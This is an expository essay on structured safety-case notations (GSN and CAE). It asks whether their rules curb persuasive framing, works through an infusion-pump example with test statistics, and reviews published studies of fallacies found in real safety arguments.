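# Structured safety-argument notations (GSN and CAE) as limits on persuasive writing

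## Safety cases, the two notations and the problem of persuasion

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a nuclear reactor, a drug pump or a military aircraft is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The usual British definition comes from a defence standard, Def Stan 00-056, and appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance. It requires the argument and evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for that use and setting.

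Since the 1990s many engineers have drawn the safety argument as a diagram, alongside or instead of prose. The two dominant notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard. In both, the writer breaks the argument into short statements, puts each in its own box and joins the boxes with arrows. The notations' inventors largely left open whether this discipline limits a writer's power to persuade or only makes the persuasion harder to notice.

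### Who writes and who accepts

Early safety law prescribed particular remedies. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where 204 miners suffocated in 1862 after the only shaft was blocked. British law then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued instead that those who create a risk should control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the means open. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Rushby reports that reportable accidents offshore fell by more than 75% within a decade, but this comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to safety cases rather than other changes the industry made after the disaster.

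Under the new arrangement, the safety case regime, the organisation that builds or runs the system also chooses the evidence and explains why it is enough, whereas an inspector with a boiler code checks the boiler against the code. The drafter is the person, team or AI system that writes the case, and the assessor is the person or body that reads it and decides whether to accept it. In British defence, contractors and the ministry's project teams supply the material, independent specialists review it where necessary, and some cases then go to an outside regulator.

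In principle, the drafter of a safety case need not care whether its conclusion is favourable. Lord Cullen described the safety case as how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* repeats the phrase with approval. On that view, the drafter is also the case's first sceptic and learns something useful if the argument fails.

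A project is usually waiting for its safety case to be accepted. The ASEMS procedure calls for safety case reports before user trials, before production and before entry into service, so a rejected case can delay any of these. It also warns project managers not to let pressure to reach a milestone rush their decisions about "caveats", the temporary limits on use that let a project go ahead with safety information missing. The warning suggests that projects do feel this pressure.

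Assessors start at a disadvantage because developers know more about their products than regulators do. Tim Kelly, the York engineer whose doctoral thesis gave GSN its method, gives this imbalance as one reason for having safety cases. In *Introduction to Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) also calls them "large, complex, technical and political documents". The document submitted for approval is commonly a safety case report, a summary whose drafter decides what to include from the full body of test results, analyses and design records.

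### Compelling and valid

"Compelling" describes an argument's effect on a reader, whereas "valid" describes a relation between evidence and conclusion that is the same for every reader. Official definitions tend to pair the two qualities as if they came together. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, gives Adelard's version, a "convincing and valid argument", and adds that convincing people is a socio-technical process in which communication and consensus-building matter a great deal. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference document for GSN, defines the assurance case, a broader term than safety case that also covers properties such as security. Its definition requires the argument to be "reasoned and compelling" but does not use the word "valid".

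A safety case can have one of these qualities without the other. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whose 1995 complaint Rushby quotes, had studied industrial safety cases and found that they had to annotate and cross-reference the text before they could see the argument. The argument was often good, but a less patient reader would have missed it. A case can also persuade a reader and still fail. Suppose a manufacturer submits a thick, lucid report of successful software tests, but the testers had loaded a different version of the software from the one on sale. The prose would not reveal this mistake, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* among the ways test evidence can fail to support a claim.

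Validity also has a looser meaning in safety cases than in logic, where an argument is valid if its premises could not be true and its conclusion false. Safety arguments are mostly inductive, so true premises would make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Rushby points out that there is no generally accepted method for measuring the strength of an inductive argument, and that the standards which demand a compelling, comprehensible and valid case give little firm guidance on judging one. Acceptance therefore depends on the assessor's judgement, which persuasive writing can influence.

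### Toulmin, York and Adelard

Rushby traces the structured safety case to the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system. Safety cases were then narratives about the design and its rationale, and engineers had no good way to fit computers into them, so they began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. For years that argument was written in prose, with the results that Wilson, Kelly and McDermid described. The University of York's account of the impact of its own research, *The Goal Structuring Notation*, describes narrative text as unclear, poorly structured and hard to understand.

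Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s proposed a model of argument intended for law, science and everyday disputes. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, a short summary from the British defence laboratory, sets out its six parts. For an invented hospital drug pump, the claim might be that the pump will not give an overdose, and the data might be 500 test runs without one. The warrant is the reason the data support the claim, here that pumps which pass this test rarely overdose patients in use. The backing is the support for the warrant, perhaps the service record of earlier pumps. The qualifier states how strongly the data support the claim ("very probably"), and the rebuttal states when the warrant would not hold, for instance if nurses enter doses in a different unit from the one used in testing.

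York's researchers first tried to apply this model directly, in a project called ASAM. Their industrial users needed to present reasoning at several levels of detail, so the team combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based requirements engineering, which splits broad goals into smaller ones. GSN came out of the successor project, ASAM-II, in the early 1990s. Adelard also developed its approach from Toulmin's ideas, and from its experience of assessing real cases, including the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

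Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence was unfortunate. In classical logic, one can check the reasoning without knowing the subject, because anyone who accepts the premises and the rules must accept the conclusion. Toulmin was concerned with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he gave up separating the reasoning from the subject. Rushby would rather adapt classical logic to inductive arguments than abandon it. The dispute matters in practice because, if the soundness of a warrant depends on facts about pumps, an assessor who knows the notation but little about pumps cannot tell a good step from a bad one.

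Adelard's CAE also has no separate element for Toulmin's qualifier or rebuttal. Bishop and colleagues describe Toulmin's scheme as having four parts: claim, grounds (their word for the data), warrant and backing. CAE's "claim" and "evidence" correspond to the first two, and its "argument" combines the others. Core GSN has no separate element for the qualifier or rebuttal either, although in 2021 version 3 of the standard added an optional extension for recording challenges. The basic symbols therefore give a drafter far fewer places to record doubts about a claim than support for it.

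### The elements, and one small argument

Core GSN has six elements. The table gives each with its nearest CAE counterpart, following Rushby's comparison where he makes one.

| GSN element | Drawn as | What the drafter puts in it | Nearest CAE element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The step from a goal to the goals beneath it | Argument |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
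| Context | Box with rounded ends | Scope, definitions, conditions, or a pointer to them | No exact match; an optional note of system information comes closest |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | Side-claim |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Part of the argument node |

Two kinds of link join the elements of a GSN argument. A SupportedBy link, with a solid arrowhead, runs from a claim down to whatever supports it. An InContextOf link, with a hollow arrowhead, attaches a context, assumption or justification to a goal or strategy. CAE arrows run the other way, from the support up to the claim. A CAE side-claim states the conditions under which an argument step holds, which makes part of the warrant explicit. On Rushby's reading, the larger difference is that CAE users spend more effort on justifying each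 step, while GSN users spend more on the argument's overall shape.

The drug pump's maker might write, "Extensive testing has confirmed that the pump guards against overdose, the principal danger to patients, and it is therefore safe for ward use." In GSN this becomes four nodes in a column. The top node is a goal, "The pump is acceptably safe to use on a hospital ward". Solid arrows lead down from it to a strategy, "Argument over every identified hazard", then to another goal, "The pump stops before it delivers an overdose", and then to a solution, "Overdose test report". Hawkins and colleagues build a simplified example in much the same way, with more branches.

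In CAE, readers start at the bottom of the column. The test report is evidence for the claim that the pump stops in time. That claim connects to an argument node, "Decomposition by hazard", which supports the top claim. Adelard's method also calls for a side-claim at the argument node, which here would have to be something like "Overdose is the only serious hazard on a ward". The GSN drafter could attach the same sentence to the strategy as an assumption, or leave it out.

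The diagram improves on the original sentence. It drops "extensive" and "principal", and it turns "therefore" into a visible step with only one goal beneath it. An assessor can point to that step and ask about the other hazards. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group claims this kind of benefit for GSN. It says a reader of the standard's sample diagram might reasonably question one of its steps, and the discussion could lead to a demand for a missing justification.

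But the word "identified" limits the claim to hazards on a list kept in another document. If the list's author never considered air bubbles in the tubing, every node in the diagram can still be true, and the missing branch may even make it look tidier.

### Persuasive framing and two hypotheses

Persuasive framing means choices of wording, order, scope, emphasis or omission that make a reader more likely to accept a claim without giving better reason to. It need not involve a false statement. "Extensive testing" is framing by wording, and the short hazard list is framing by omission, whether or not the drafter intended it. Persuasion is a fault only when it leads readers to accept more than the evidence supports. The GSN standard itself describes an argument as an attempt to persuade others of an overall claim through supporting claims, and a drafter who wins acceptance with a better test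 has not used persuasive framing.

One hypothesis is that structure removes the room for framing. A box has space for a sentence but little space for language that sets a tone. Each inference has its own arrow, so a drafter cannot use good prose to cover a gap in the argument, and the assessor can challenge the steps one at a time. If this hypothesis is right, assessors should find more flaws in a structured case than in the same case written as prose, and drafters who know this should leave fewer flaws in their structured cases.

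The rival displacement hypothesis is that structure moves framing to parts of the case that readers check less. The drafter still words the top claim, writes the definitions in the context nodes, compiles the hazard list and decides which evidence to leave out. A neat diagram may also make the case seem rigorous. If the hypothesis is right, flaws in structured cases should be concentrated in those parts, and readers should become more confident but no more accurate.

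Hawkins and colleagues, who are among the people behind GSN, write that a graphical form makes the structure of an argument clear but cannot ensure that the argument is "good". The GSN standard has a similar disclaimer, and its guidance treats critical review as essential for removing potential bias. According to the University of York, Adelard reported around 2013 that 75% of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. Yet the Military Aviation Authority, in a manual that draws on research from 2016, still complains that air safety cases are too often mere stores of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The manual does not record which of those cases used GSN, so the complaint is weak evidence about the notation, but it does show that the problem persisted after GSN was widely adopted.

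None of this settles which hypothesis is right, and both could be partly true. A notation might remove most of the loaded adjectives without changing which hazards the safety case covers. Whether that would help an assessor depends on whether the adjectives were misleading readers or prompting them to ask questions. The phrase "extensive testing" gives a reader at least some reason to ask how extensive the testing was, but a hazard missing from a diagram prompts no question.

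## What the notations' rules check and what they leave to the drafter

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group divides its GSN standard into binding definitions and optional guidance. The definitions cover which elements exist, how a drafter may link them and what grammatical form their text must take. The guidance covers good practice, including how to argue clearly and honestly. A diagram that obeys the definitions is well-formed, even if the drafter ignores all of the guidance.

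### What makes a GSN diagram well-formed

Every goal must contain a single statement with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, such as "The pump stops before it delivers an overdose". "Pump safety" does not qualify because it asserts nothing that could be true or false. A solution must be a noun phrase, such as "Overdose test report", because it points to evidence and makes no claim. A context node may name a document or explain a term in a full sentence. Assumptions and justifications need full sentences, while a strategy needs only a brief description of the approach.

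A SupportedBy link may run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. It may not run from a strategy straight to a solution, so the drafter has to insert a goal that states what the evidence shows. The diagram must also contain no loops, so no goal may support itself, even through other goals.

A drafter who has no support for a claim can mark it as undeveloped, with a hollow diamond, or enter it as an assumption. The core rules forbid neither in a finished case, but the diamond marks a visible gap, while an assumption looks to a reader like a completed part of the argument. The working group's example of an assumption is "All credible hazards have been identified", which may be the most important claim in any case that argues hazard by hazard.

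A drafter who links two goals beneath a third also asserts that the truth of the lower two is enough to establish the third, but no rule checks whether it is.

### What software can check and what needs judgement

The working group recommends that reviewers first work out what the argument is and then check its form. Next, they ask whether the drafter has explained enough for them to judge it, look for weaknesses in the reasoning, and finally audit the evidence. The group suggests automating only some of the checks on form. A program can find forbidden links, loops, claims with nothing beneath them and fragments that connect to nothing else. When Rushby looked at the tools in 2015, ASCE, Adelard's widely used editor for both notations, seemed to him not to interpret the arguments in it at all.

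The ban on loops does not rule out circular reasoning that merely rewords a claim. If a drafter supports "The pump is safe" with "The pump does not endanger patients", the reasoning is circular, but the diagram contains no loop because the two goals are separate boxes and no arrow runs back.

Software could also search for vague words. The working group lists fourteen that need a precise definition in a context node, including "appropriate", "effective", "normal" and "timely". "Acceptably", "sufficiently" and "rigorous" are not on the list. The guidance lets the drafter leave "safe" undefined in the top goal, on the grounds that the argument beneath it supplies the meaning. This is somewhat reasonable, because a full definition of safety for a complex system would amount to most of the case. But it means the drafter decides what counts as safe by choosing what to argue.

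The later stages of review depend on people who know the subject. They have to ask whether evidence about some hazards can support a claim about all of them, and whether two reassuring analyses rest on the same flawed model. They also have to notice when a drafter has narrowed a claim until it is useless, as in the working group's example, "The system is safe on Tuesdays". According to the guidance, a good case cannot be selective about its evidence, but a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to know that evidence is missing.

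### Side-claims and building blocks in CAE

GSN lets drafters omit a strategy and its justification when they think the step is obvious. Rushby objects that different readers may then supply different reasons for the same step. CAE gives drafters less freedom here, because an argument node, with its side-claim, normally stands between a claim and the claims that support it.

Adelard's method also offers drafters a small set of standard steps, known as building blocks. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived them from the structures of real cases. There are five:

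- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for instance by component, by function or by mode of operation.
- Substitution transfers a claim from one thing to an equivalent one, such as from a tested prototype to the product on sale.
- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, such as a maximum failure rate.
- Calculation derives a claim from the values in other claims.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to the evidence for it.

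Rushby shows why decomposition needs a side-claim. An engineer might reasonably argue that a program will produce no runtime errors because none of its components will. The same pattern fails for an aircraft, which can be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. To argue this way about the aircraft, the drafter would have to write a side-claim that safe parts make a safe whole, and an assessor could then reject that claim.

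A tool can check that the drafter has filled in a side-claim, but not that it is true. A manufacturer that relies on tests of an older pump, for example, can use the substitution block and assert in the side-claim that the new pump is equivalent. Rushby was surprised that Adelard's list of decompositions did not include splitting a claim by hazard, one of the most common ways to organise a safety argument. He thought Adelard might regard it as a form of decomposition by environment.

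### An infusion pump in prose and in GSN

Suppose the maker of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein at a controlled rate, submits this paragraph:

> Hospitals have trusted our pumps for thirty years. This model has now completed 10,000 hours of rigorous testing without a serious failure. Our engineers have dealt with every identified hazard, and the pump is acceptably safe for use on wards.

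To convert prose into GSN, the working group advises drafters to highlight each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, work out the links between them, and then redraw the argument. The result here might be:

- Goal 1: "The pump is acceptably safe for use on wards"
- Strategy 1, under Goal 1: "Argument over all identified hazards", with a context node that points to the hazard log
- Goals 2 to 4, under Strategy 1: "The risk of overdose is sufficiently mitigated", and the same for underdose and power loss, each with a solution that points to an analysis
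- Goal 5, under Goal 1: "The pump completed 10,000 hours of testing without a serious failure"
- Solution 1, under Goal 5: "Endurance test report"

The reference to thirty years of trust is gone, and so is the paragraph's confident tone. To keep the reference, the drafter would have to write a goal such as "Earlier models have a good service record" and attach the evidence, and an assessor could then ask how much the new pump has in common with the old ones. The drafter dropped "rigorous" only to follow the advice to keep the text brief, since "The pump completed 10,000 hours of rigorous testing" would also be a well-formed goal.

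The rules allow "acceptably" to stay in the top goal without a threshold. The working group's own examples differ on this point. Its industrial press example leaves "acceptably safe" to be defined in the argument, while its insulin pump example attaches a definition of "adequately safe". Both are well-formed. The rules also allow "identified" and "serious" to stay, which leaves the maker to decide which failures count.

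Neither the paragraph nor the diagram gives the test conditions. The testers may have pumped water at one steady rate, on mains power, in a cool laboratory. The 10,000 hours could mean one pump running for nearly fourteen months or 1,000 pumps running for ten hours each, and the short runs would reveal almost nothing about wear. The test report may well explain all this, but the solution node gives only its title.

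The 10,000 hours of testing are also weak evidence of safety. If serious failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). When T is 10,000, this probability is 5% if λ is about 3 in 10,000. The tests therefore support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the pump has fewer than about 3 serious failures per 10,000 hours. At that limit, a hospital with 100 pumps in constant use would see a serious failure about every 33 hours on average. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests are too short to establish that. To support a limit of one serious failure per million hours at the same confidence, the maker would need about 3 million hours without one.

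GSN does not require the drafter to state any of this. Goal 5 is true and well-formed, and it describes the evidence directly beneath it, as the guidance recommends. In CAE, a drafter who used a concretion block would have to replace "acceptably safe" with something more precise. If the drafter chose a failure rate, a calculation block would show any gap between that rate and 3 in 10,000. But the drafter could choose a rate that the tests already satisfy.

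The table shows how the notations affect the devices in this paragraph and two others that a drafter might use.

| Persuasive device | Example | Effect of the notation |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Rigorous testing" | Advice on brevity discourages it, but no GSN rule forbids it |
| Reputation | "Hospitals have trusted our pumps" | It drops out unless the drafter restates it as a claim with evidence |
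| An implied inference | "Dealt with every hazard, and the pump is safe" | The link becomes visible; CAE also calls for a side-claim, while GSN makes the reason optional |
| A vague standard | "Acceptably safe" | It survives in GSN; a CAE concretion block replaces it with a criterion of the drafter's choosing |
| Narrow scope | "Every identified hazard" | It survives, and in GSN the completeness of the list can be a bare assumption |
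| An impressive number | "10,000 hours" | It survives, with no need to state what the number supports |
| Repetition | One test cited as three reasons | Reuse is obvious if the drafter draws one solution node, but less so with three |
| Omission | No mention of test conditions or failed tests | No effect on form; an assessor has to know what to look for |

### Making every step deductive

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter approach in which reasoning steps are deductive wherever possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be too. They argue that this leaves doubts with "nowhere to hide", because the drafter has to write down everything the step relies on.

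Controlling three hazards does not guarantee that the pump is safe. The drafter would need a side-claim that the log contains every hazard of ward use, and another that the hazards cause no further danger in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence for such side-claims, so the drafter could no longer enter the log's completeness as a bare assumption. This improves on GSN's rules because an assessor who reads "The hazard log contains every hazard of ward use" is much more likely to ask about air bubbles than one who reads "all identified hazards".

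Their own example is a reliability case based on random tests, of a kind used for some nuclear systems. Its first claim is that the system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if earlier failures are ignored, so they revise the claim to N successive demands without failure, and no other failures. Goal 5 has the same weakness, since the pump's 10,000 hours might have followed an earlier run that ended in a serious failure.

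Bloomfield and Rushby found this flaw by asking whether an unreliable system could have produced the same evidence. One measure they discuss, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

A result near zero means that the evidence hardly distinguishes the claim from the alternative. Suppose the maker claims one serious failure per million hours, and the alternative is a pump ten times worse. The better pump would complete 10,000 hours without a serious failure 99% of the time, and the worse one about 90% of the time, so the measure comes to about 0.04. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements to numbers, but even a rough judgement should show that the test is weak evidence for such a demanding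 claim.

Consider an argument with three premises: the log contains every hazard, every hazard in the log is sufficiently mitigated, and a pump whose hazards are all sufficiently mitigated is acceptably safe. The conclusion that the pump is acceptably safe follows from the argument's form, whatever "hazard", "sufficiently" and "acceptably safe" mean, so checking the logic cannot reveal that the log omits air bubbles. The last premise is also loaded, because it makes a pump count as safe once its maker considers the mitigation sufficient.

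A drafter can make any step deductive by adding the premise "If the claims below are true, the claim above is true". For unfinished cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar side-claim that reads "something missing here". It completes the logic but has no evidence, so the gap stays visible. A less scrupulous drafter could fill the same gap with a plausible engineering statement and attach a report. The assessor would still have to judge the statement and the report, but the statement would at least be explicit.

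In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, treat logical soundness as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside probability, challenges to the argument and the risks that remain. They ask only that premises be "reasonable or plausible", and a short summary from SRI International, Rushby's employer, keeps the claims in natural language.

### Translating the argument into logic

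Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues point out in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that GSN tools treat the text in each node as a black box. They propose translating the text into predicate logic, a formal language that represents objects, their properties and the relations between them. For example, "System x is safe when hazards are avoided" becomes isSafe(system(x), Condition(hazards are avoided)). To build their first vocabulary, they identified the most frequent terms in a preliminary safety case for European air traffic management.

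They then describe how a program could check for six fallacies from an existing catalogue. It would look for circular arguments by tracing claims that reappear in their own support, which could catch some loops that GSN's rule misses. It would look for appeals to an improper authority by checking each cited standard against a database of the fields where it applies. Separate symbols for "safe" and "reliable" would stop a drafter from using the words interchangeably. The program would also flag any step from "safe under this condition" to simply "safe".

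If the formal version recorded that the pump was safe under laboratory conditions, that last check could flag the conclusion that it was safe on a ward. But the translator would first have to add the laboratory conditions, which the original paragraph left out. The vocabulary also allows adverbs, so a drafter could record that a review took place "rigorously".

Two of the other checks are easy to satisfy without improving the argument. When a drafter argues that a system is safe because its parts are, the program checks for a premise that the parts do not interact. When a drafter argues that a new system is safe because it resembles an old one, it checks for a premise that the differences are minor. The warning about a missing premise is useful, but it goes away once the drafter adds the premise, whether or not the premise is true. An engineer still has to check whether it is.

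Yuan and colleagues built fallacy detection into an existing review tool but acknowledge that they did not adequately evaluate it. They suggest testing it on real safety cases in which other researchers have already found fallacies. They left several fallacies for future work, including hasty generalisation, omission of key evidence and failure to address counter-evidence. A program that reads only the diagram could not find a failed test that the drafter left out, although a program with access to the maker's full test records might.

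## Fallacies found in published safety cases

Very few researchers have published flaw-by-flaw reviews of real safety cases. The main attempt is *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), in which Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested their suspicion that safety arguments often contain fallacies, which are recognised types of bad reasoning such as assuming the conclusion or citing irrelevant evidence. The suspicion grew out of their work on accidents, including a major airline accident to which the failure of an altitude warning system had contributed.

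### Three cases and two reviewers

The team searched for publicly available safety arguments and found eight, from fields including car engineering, commuter rail, nuclear engineering and air traffic management. They picked three that were organised clearly enough for non-experts to follow.

Two of the three safety cases came from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across much of Europe. One supported a plan to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft so that more could use the same airspace. The other was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering the airspace of all Eurocontrol's member states. Both documents were mostly prose but included GSN diagrams, and the reviewers read only the diagrams to keep the work manageable. In the third case, the Swiss radioactive waste organisation Nagra argued in bulleted prose that a waste store in a rock formation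 called the Opalinus Clay could meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.

Two of the authors read each case independently. They highlighted every passage they thought faulty, noted why, and classified the faults using a textbook of fallacies by the philosopher T. Edward Damer. They then pooled their notes and agreed on which findings were fallacies. They judged the form of the arguments and did not try to establish whether the airspace or the waste store was safe.

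| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| European whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Opalinus Clay waste store | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Greenwell and colleagues do not print the "found by both" column, but it can be calculated by subtracting each total from the sum of the two reviewers' counts, because the totals count a shared finding once. The Opalinus Clay total is two because the reviewers later decided that one of reviewer A's three findings was sound reasoning.

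### What was wrong with the arguments

Of the 43 fallacies in the GSN diagrams, 16 were cases of "using the wrong reasons", where the premises do not bear on the claim above them. Another ten were ambiguous or misleading uses of language. The rest included irrelevant material, missing evidence and generalisations from too little evidence.

All 16 cases of wrong reasons were in the vertical-separation argument. In one part, the drafters claimed to have enough direct evidence that the design of the flight-crew training was valid. Of the four premises under this claim, three stated that aspects of the training programme had a specification, and only the fourth concerned whether the design was valid. A training course can have a complete specification and still teach pilots the wrong things. GSN's rules do not prevent drafters from including irrelevant premises, and four boxes under a claim look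 like more support than one.

The whole-airspace study contained two arguments for the claim that "the airspace is safe", one organised by geographic area and one by air traffic rules. Both reviewers found a fallacy of composition in each. The drafters inferred from the safety of the parts that the whole was safe, without considering how the parts affect each other. For example, the controllers of two neighbouring areas could follow the rules within their own areas but break them when one hands an aircraft over to the other.

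The reviewers had milder objections to the Opalinus Clay case. An expert panel chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the drafters did not mention the scenarios it rejected or explain why it rejected them. The drafters also described their treatment of uncertainty as "pessimistic or conservative" without giving evidence that it was, much as the pump maker's paragraph used "rigorous". They also assumed that people who might one day dig into the store would have technology not much better than today's, though Greenwell and colleagues admit that this assumption would be hard to avoid.

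The totals count every fallacy equally, so they are a poor measure of how badly the fallacies damaged each case. An irrelevant premise, which a drafter can delete, counts as much as the failure to consider handovers between controllers.

In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon counted the 45 findings by type and noted that none was strictly a formal fallacy, meaning an error that would still be visible if symbols replaced the words. Finding them required understanding what the claims meant.

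### How little the reviewers agreed

Two reviewers with some knowledge of fallacies checked the vertical-separation case for them, including misleading language. Reviewer A reported 15 fallacies and reviewer B reported 18, but only four appeared on both lists. Of the 29 distinct fallacies, A did not report 14 and B did not report 11. Each reported two examples of misleading language, but not the same two.

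The reviewers disagreed partly because they counted repeated flaws differently. Of the 16 cases of wrong reasons, 15 were the same inference, repeated by the drafters. Reviewer A flagged the first few and chose to ignore the rest, while reviewer B flagged every one. Counting the repeated inference only once reduces the total from 29 to 15. It also makes the agreement look worse, because that inference seems to be the only flaw both reviewers found.

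The reviewers agreed somewhat more about the whole-airspace case, where both found the two fallacies of composition. But reviewer A alone reported four red herrings, or irrelevant distractions, and reviewer B alone reported four additional misleading uses of language. Some of these may have been the same passages under different names. Graydon similarly says that one should not expect perfect agreement, because a single bad step can fit several definitions. Overlapping definitions cannot explain the Opalinus Clay result, though, because reviewer B found nothing there and later accepted two of reviewer A's findings.

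The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer B found four of reviewer A's ten fallacies, or 40%. If B also found 40% of the fallacies A missed, then B's eight findings imply a total of about 20, of which both reviewers missed about six. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is unreliable with numbers this small. It is too low if some fallacies were easier to spot than others, and too high if the reviewers gave the same flaw two names.

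Both reviewers could see every step in the diagrams, but they mostly challenged different steps. Greenwell and colleagues call the disparity between the reviewers' findings significant, although they used two reviewers to collect more fallacies, not to measure consistency. They suggest that reviewer A found a wider variety of fallacies because he had more training in logic and argument.

### Did GSN cause the fallacies or expose them?

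The reviewers found about four fallacies per page of GSN and one for every eleven pages of the Swiss prose. Their findings show that GSN does not prevent fallacies. The whole-airspace study, for example, used the notation but still inferred that the whole was safe because its areas were safe. It remains unknown whether the same people would have made more or fewer such mistakes in prose.

The numbers might look the same if GSN exposes fallacies that prose hides. The diagram puts each of the four premises about flight-crew training under the claim it is supposed to support, so a reviewer can compare each premise with the claim and reject three. In a paragraph about training, those three could pass as background. A reviewer would have to decide that the drafter meant them as reasons before objecting that they were the wrong ones.

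Both reviewers thought the Opalinus Clay case was the most compelling of the three. Its argument may have been the best, or its prose may have been the most persuasive, which can lead readers to stop looking for gaps. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the fallacies may also have come from condensing the argument into diagrams, and may not be present in the full safety case. A term that is ambiguous in a small box could be clearly defined in the main document, which the reviewers did not evaluate.

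The comparison is too confounded to decide between these readings. The only prose case came from a different organisation from the two GSN cases, so the difference could be between Nagra's writers and Eurocontrol's. Both Eurocontrol documents were preliminary, and one only explored whether a safety case for the whole airspace was possible. The subjects also differ. A waste store buried in rock does not depend on controllers in different countries handing aircraft to each other, so its drafters had fewer chances to overlook an interaction of that kind. A page of boxes also holds a different amount of argument from a page of bullet points.

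The vertical-separation document would have allowed a better comparison, because it had a prose body and a GSN version of the safety argument in an appendix. Another pair of reviewers could have searched the prose for fallacies, with the same authors, subject and maturity of work. If they had missed flaws in the prose that were plain in the diagram, that would have been good evidence that GSN exposes fallacies.

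The results are also a poor test of the displacement hypothesis, that flaws gather in the parts readers check less. Most of the 43 fallacies were in the wording of claims or the links between them, and only three were omissions of key evidence. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the reviewers were not experts in air traffic and read only the diagrams. They could hardly have noticed that a hazard was missing from a list in another document.

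### Thirty-three fallacies, and the ones left out

Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of fallacies in safety arguments to help other reviewers. They started from five general catalogues, including Damer's. The five had 339 entries in total, with considerable overlap. Greenwell and colleagues removed some entries and merged others to get 33 fallacies in eight categories. The examples in the table are invented claims about the infusion pump.

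| Category | Number of fallacies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The maker defines "safe" as passing its own tests, and the pump passed them |
| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Ten pages about battery life support a claim about overdose |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | The alarm is adequate because most manufacturers use the same one |
| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | The maker gives a failure rate to four figures, based on a rough estimate |
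| Unsupported assertions | 3 | The new pump is as safe as the old one, with no comparison of the two |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | The alarm worked on one ward, so it will work on every ward |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | Every component is safe, so the pump is safe |
| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | The risk is "sufficiently mitigated", with no threshold |

Damer groups fallacies by whether their premises are irrelevant, unacceptable or insufficient. Greenwell and colleagues first tried this arrangement but dropped it, partly because a reviewer has to know what is wrong with an argument before looking up the fallacy. Their own categories mostly follow the kind of argument, so a reviewer who comes across statistics can go straight to the mathematical fallacies.

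Their sample entry is "arguing from ignorance", which means supporting a claim by pointing to a lack of evidence against it. In their example, a drafter asserts that the team has identified all credible hazards because nobody has evidence of any others. The argument is no longer fallacious if the drafter can cite a sufficiently thorough search that found nothing. GSN also lets the same claim stand as a bare assumption, so a drafter could remove the fallacy just by deleting the bad reason. The diagram would be well-formed, though a reviewer could still object that the claim is unsupported.

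The team assumed that safety arguments do not contain emotional appeals or wilful attempts to deceive, so they left out fallacies of both kinds. By their own counts, this removed 72 of the 339 entries, or about a fifth. Some of these, such as threats of force and personal attacks, would be strange to find in a safety case.

The emotional appeals removed from the list include "style over substance", which means letting an argument's presentation count in its favour, and "misleading accent", which means stressing some words or facts so that they suggest more than they establish. Both are forms of persuasive framing that don't need an emotional tone. A pump maker that puts its 10,000 hours of testing in the first box and its shortest test runs in an appendix has arguably used misleading accent, but a reviewer working from the list would find no entry for it.

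The assumption had some support. Damer's textbook includes emotional appeals, but none of the 45 findings was one. The reviewers may not have been looking for them, though, and GSN's short statements leave little room for an emotional tone. Leaving out deception probably matters less, because a reviewer who finds that a failed test is missing can record an omission of key evidence without knowing whether the drafter forgot it or hid it.

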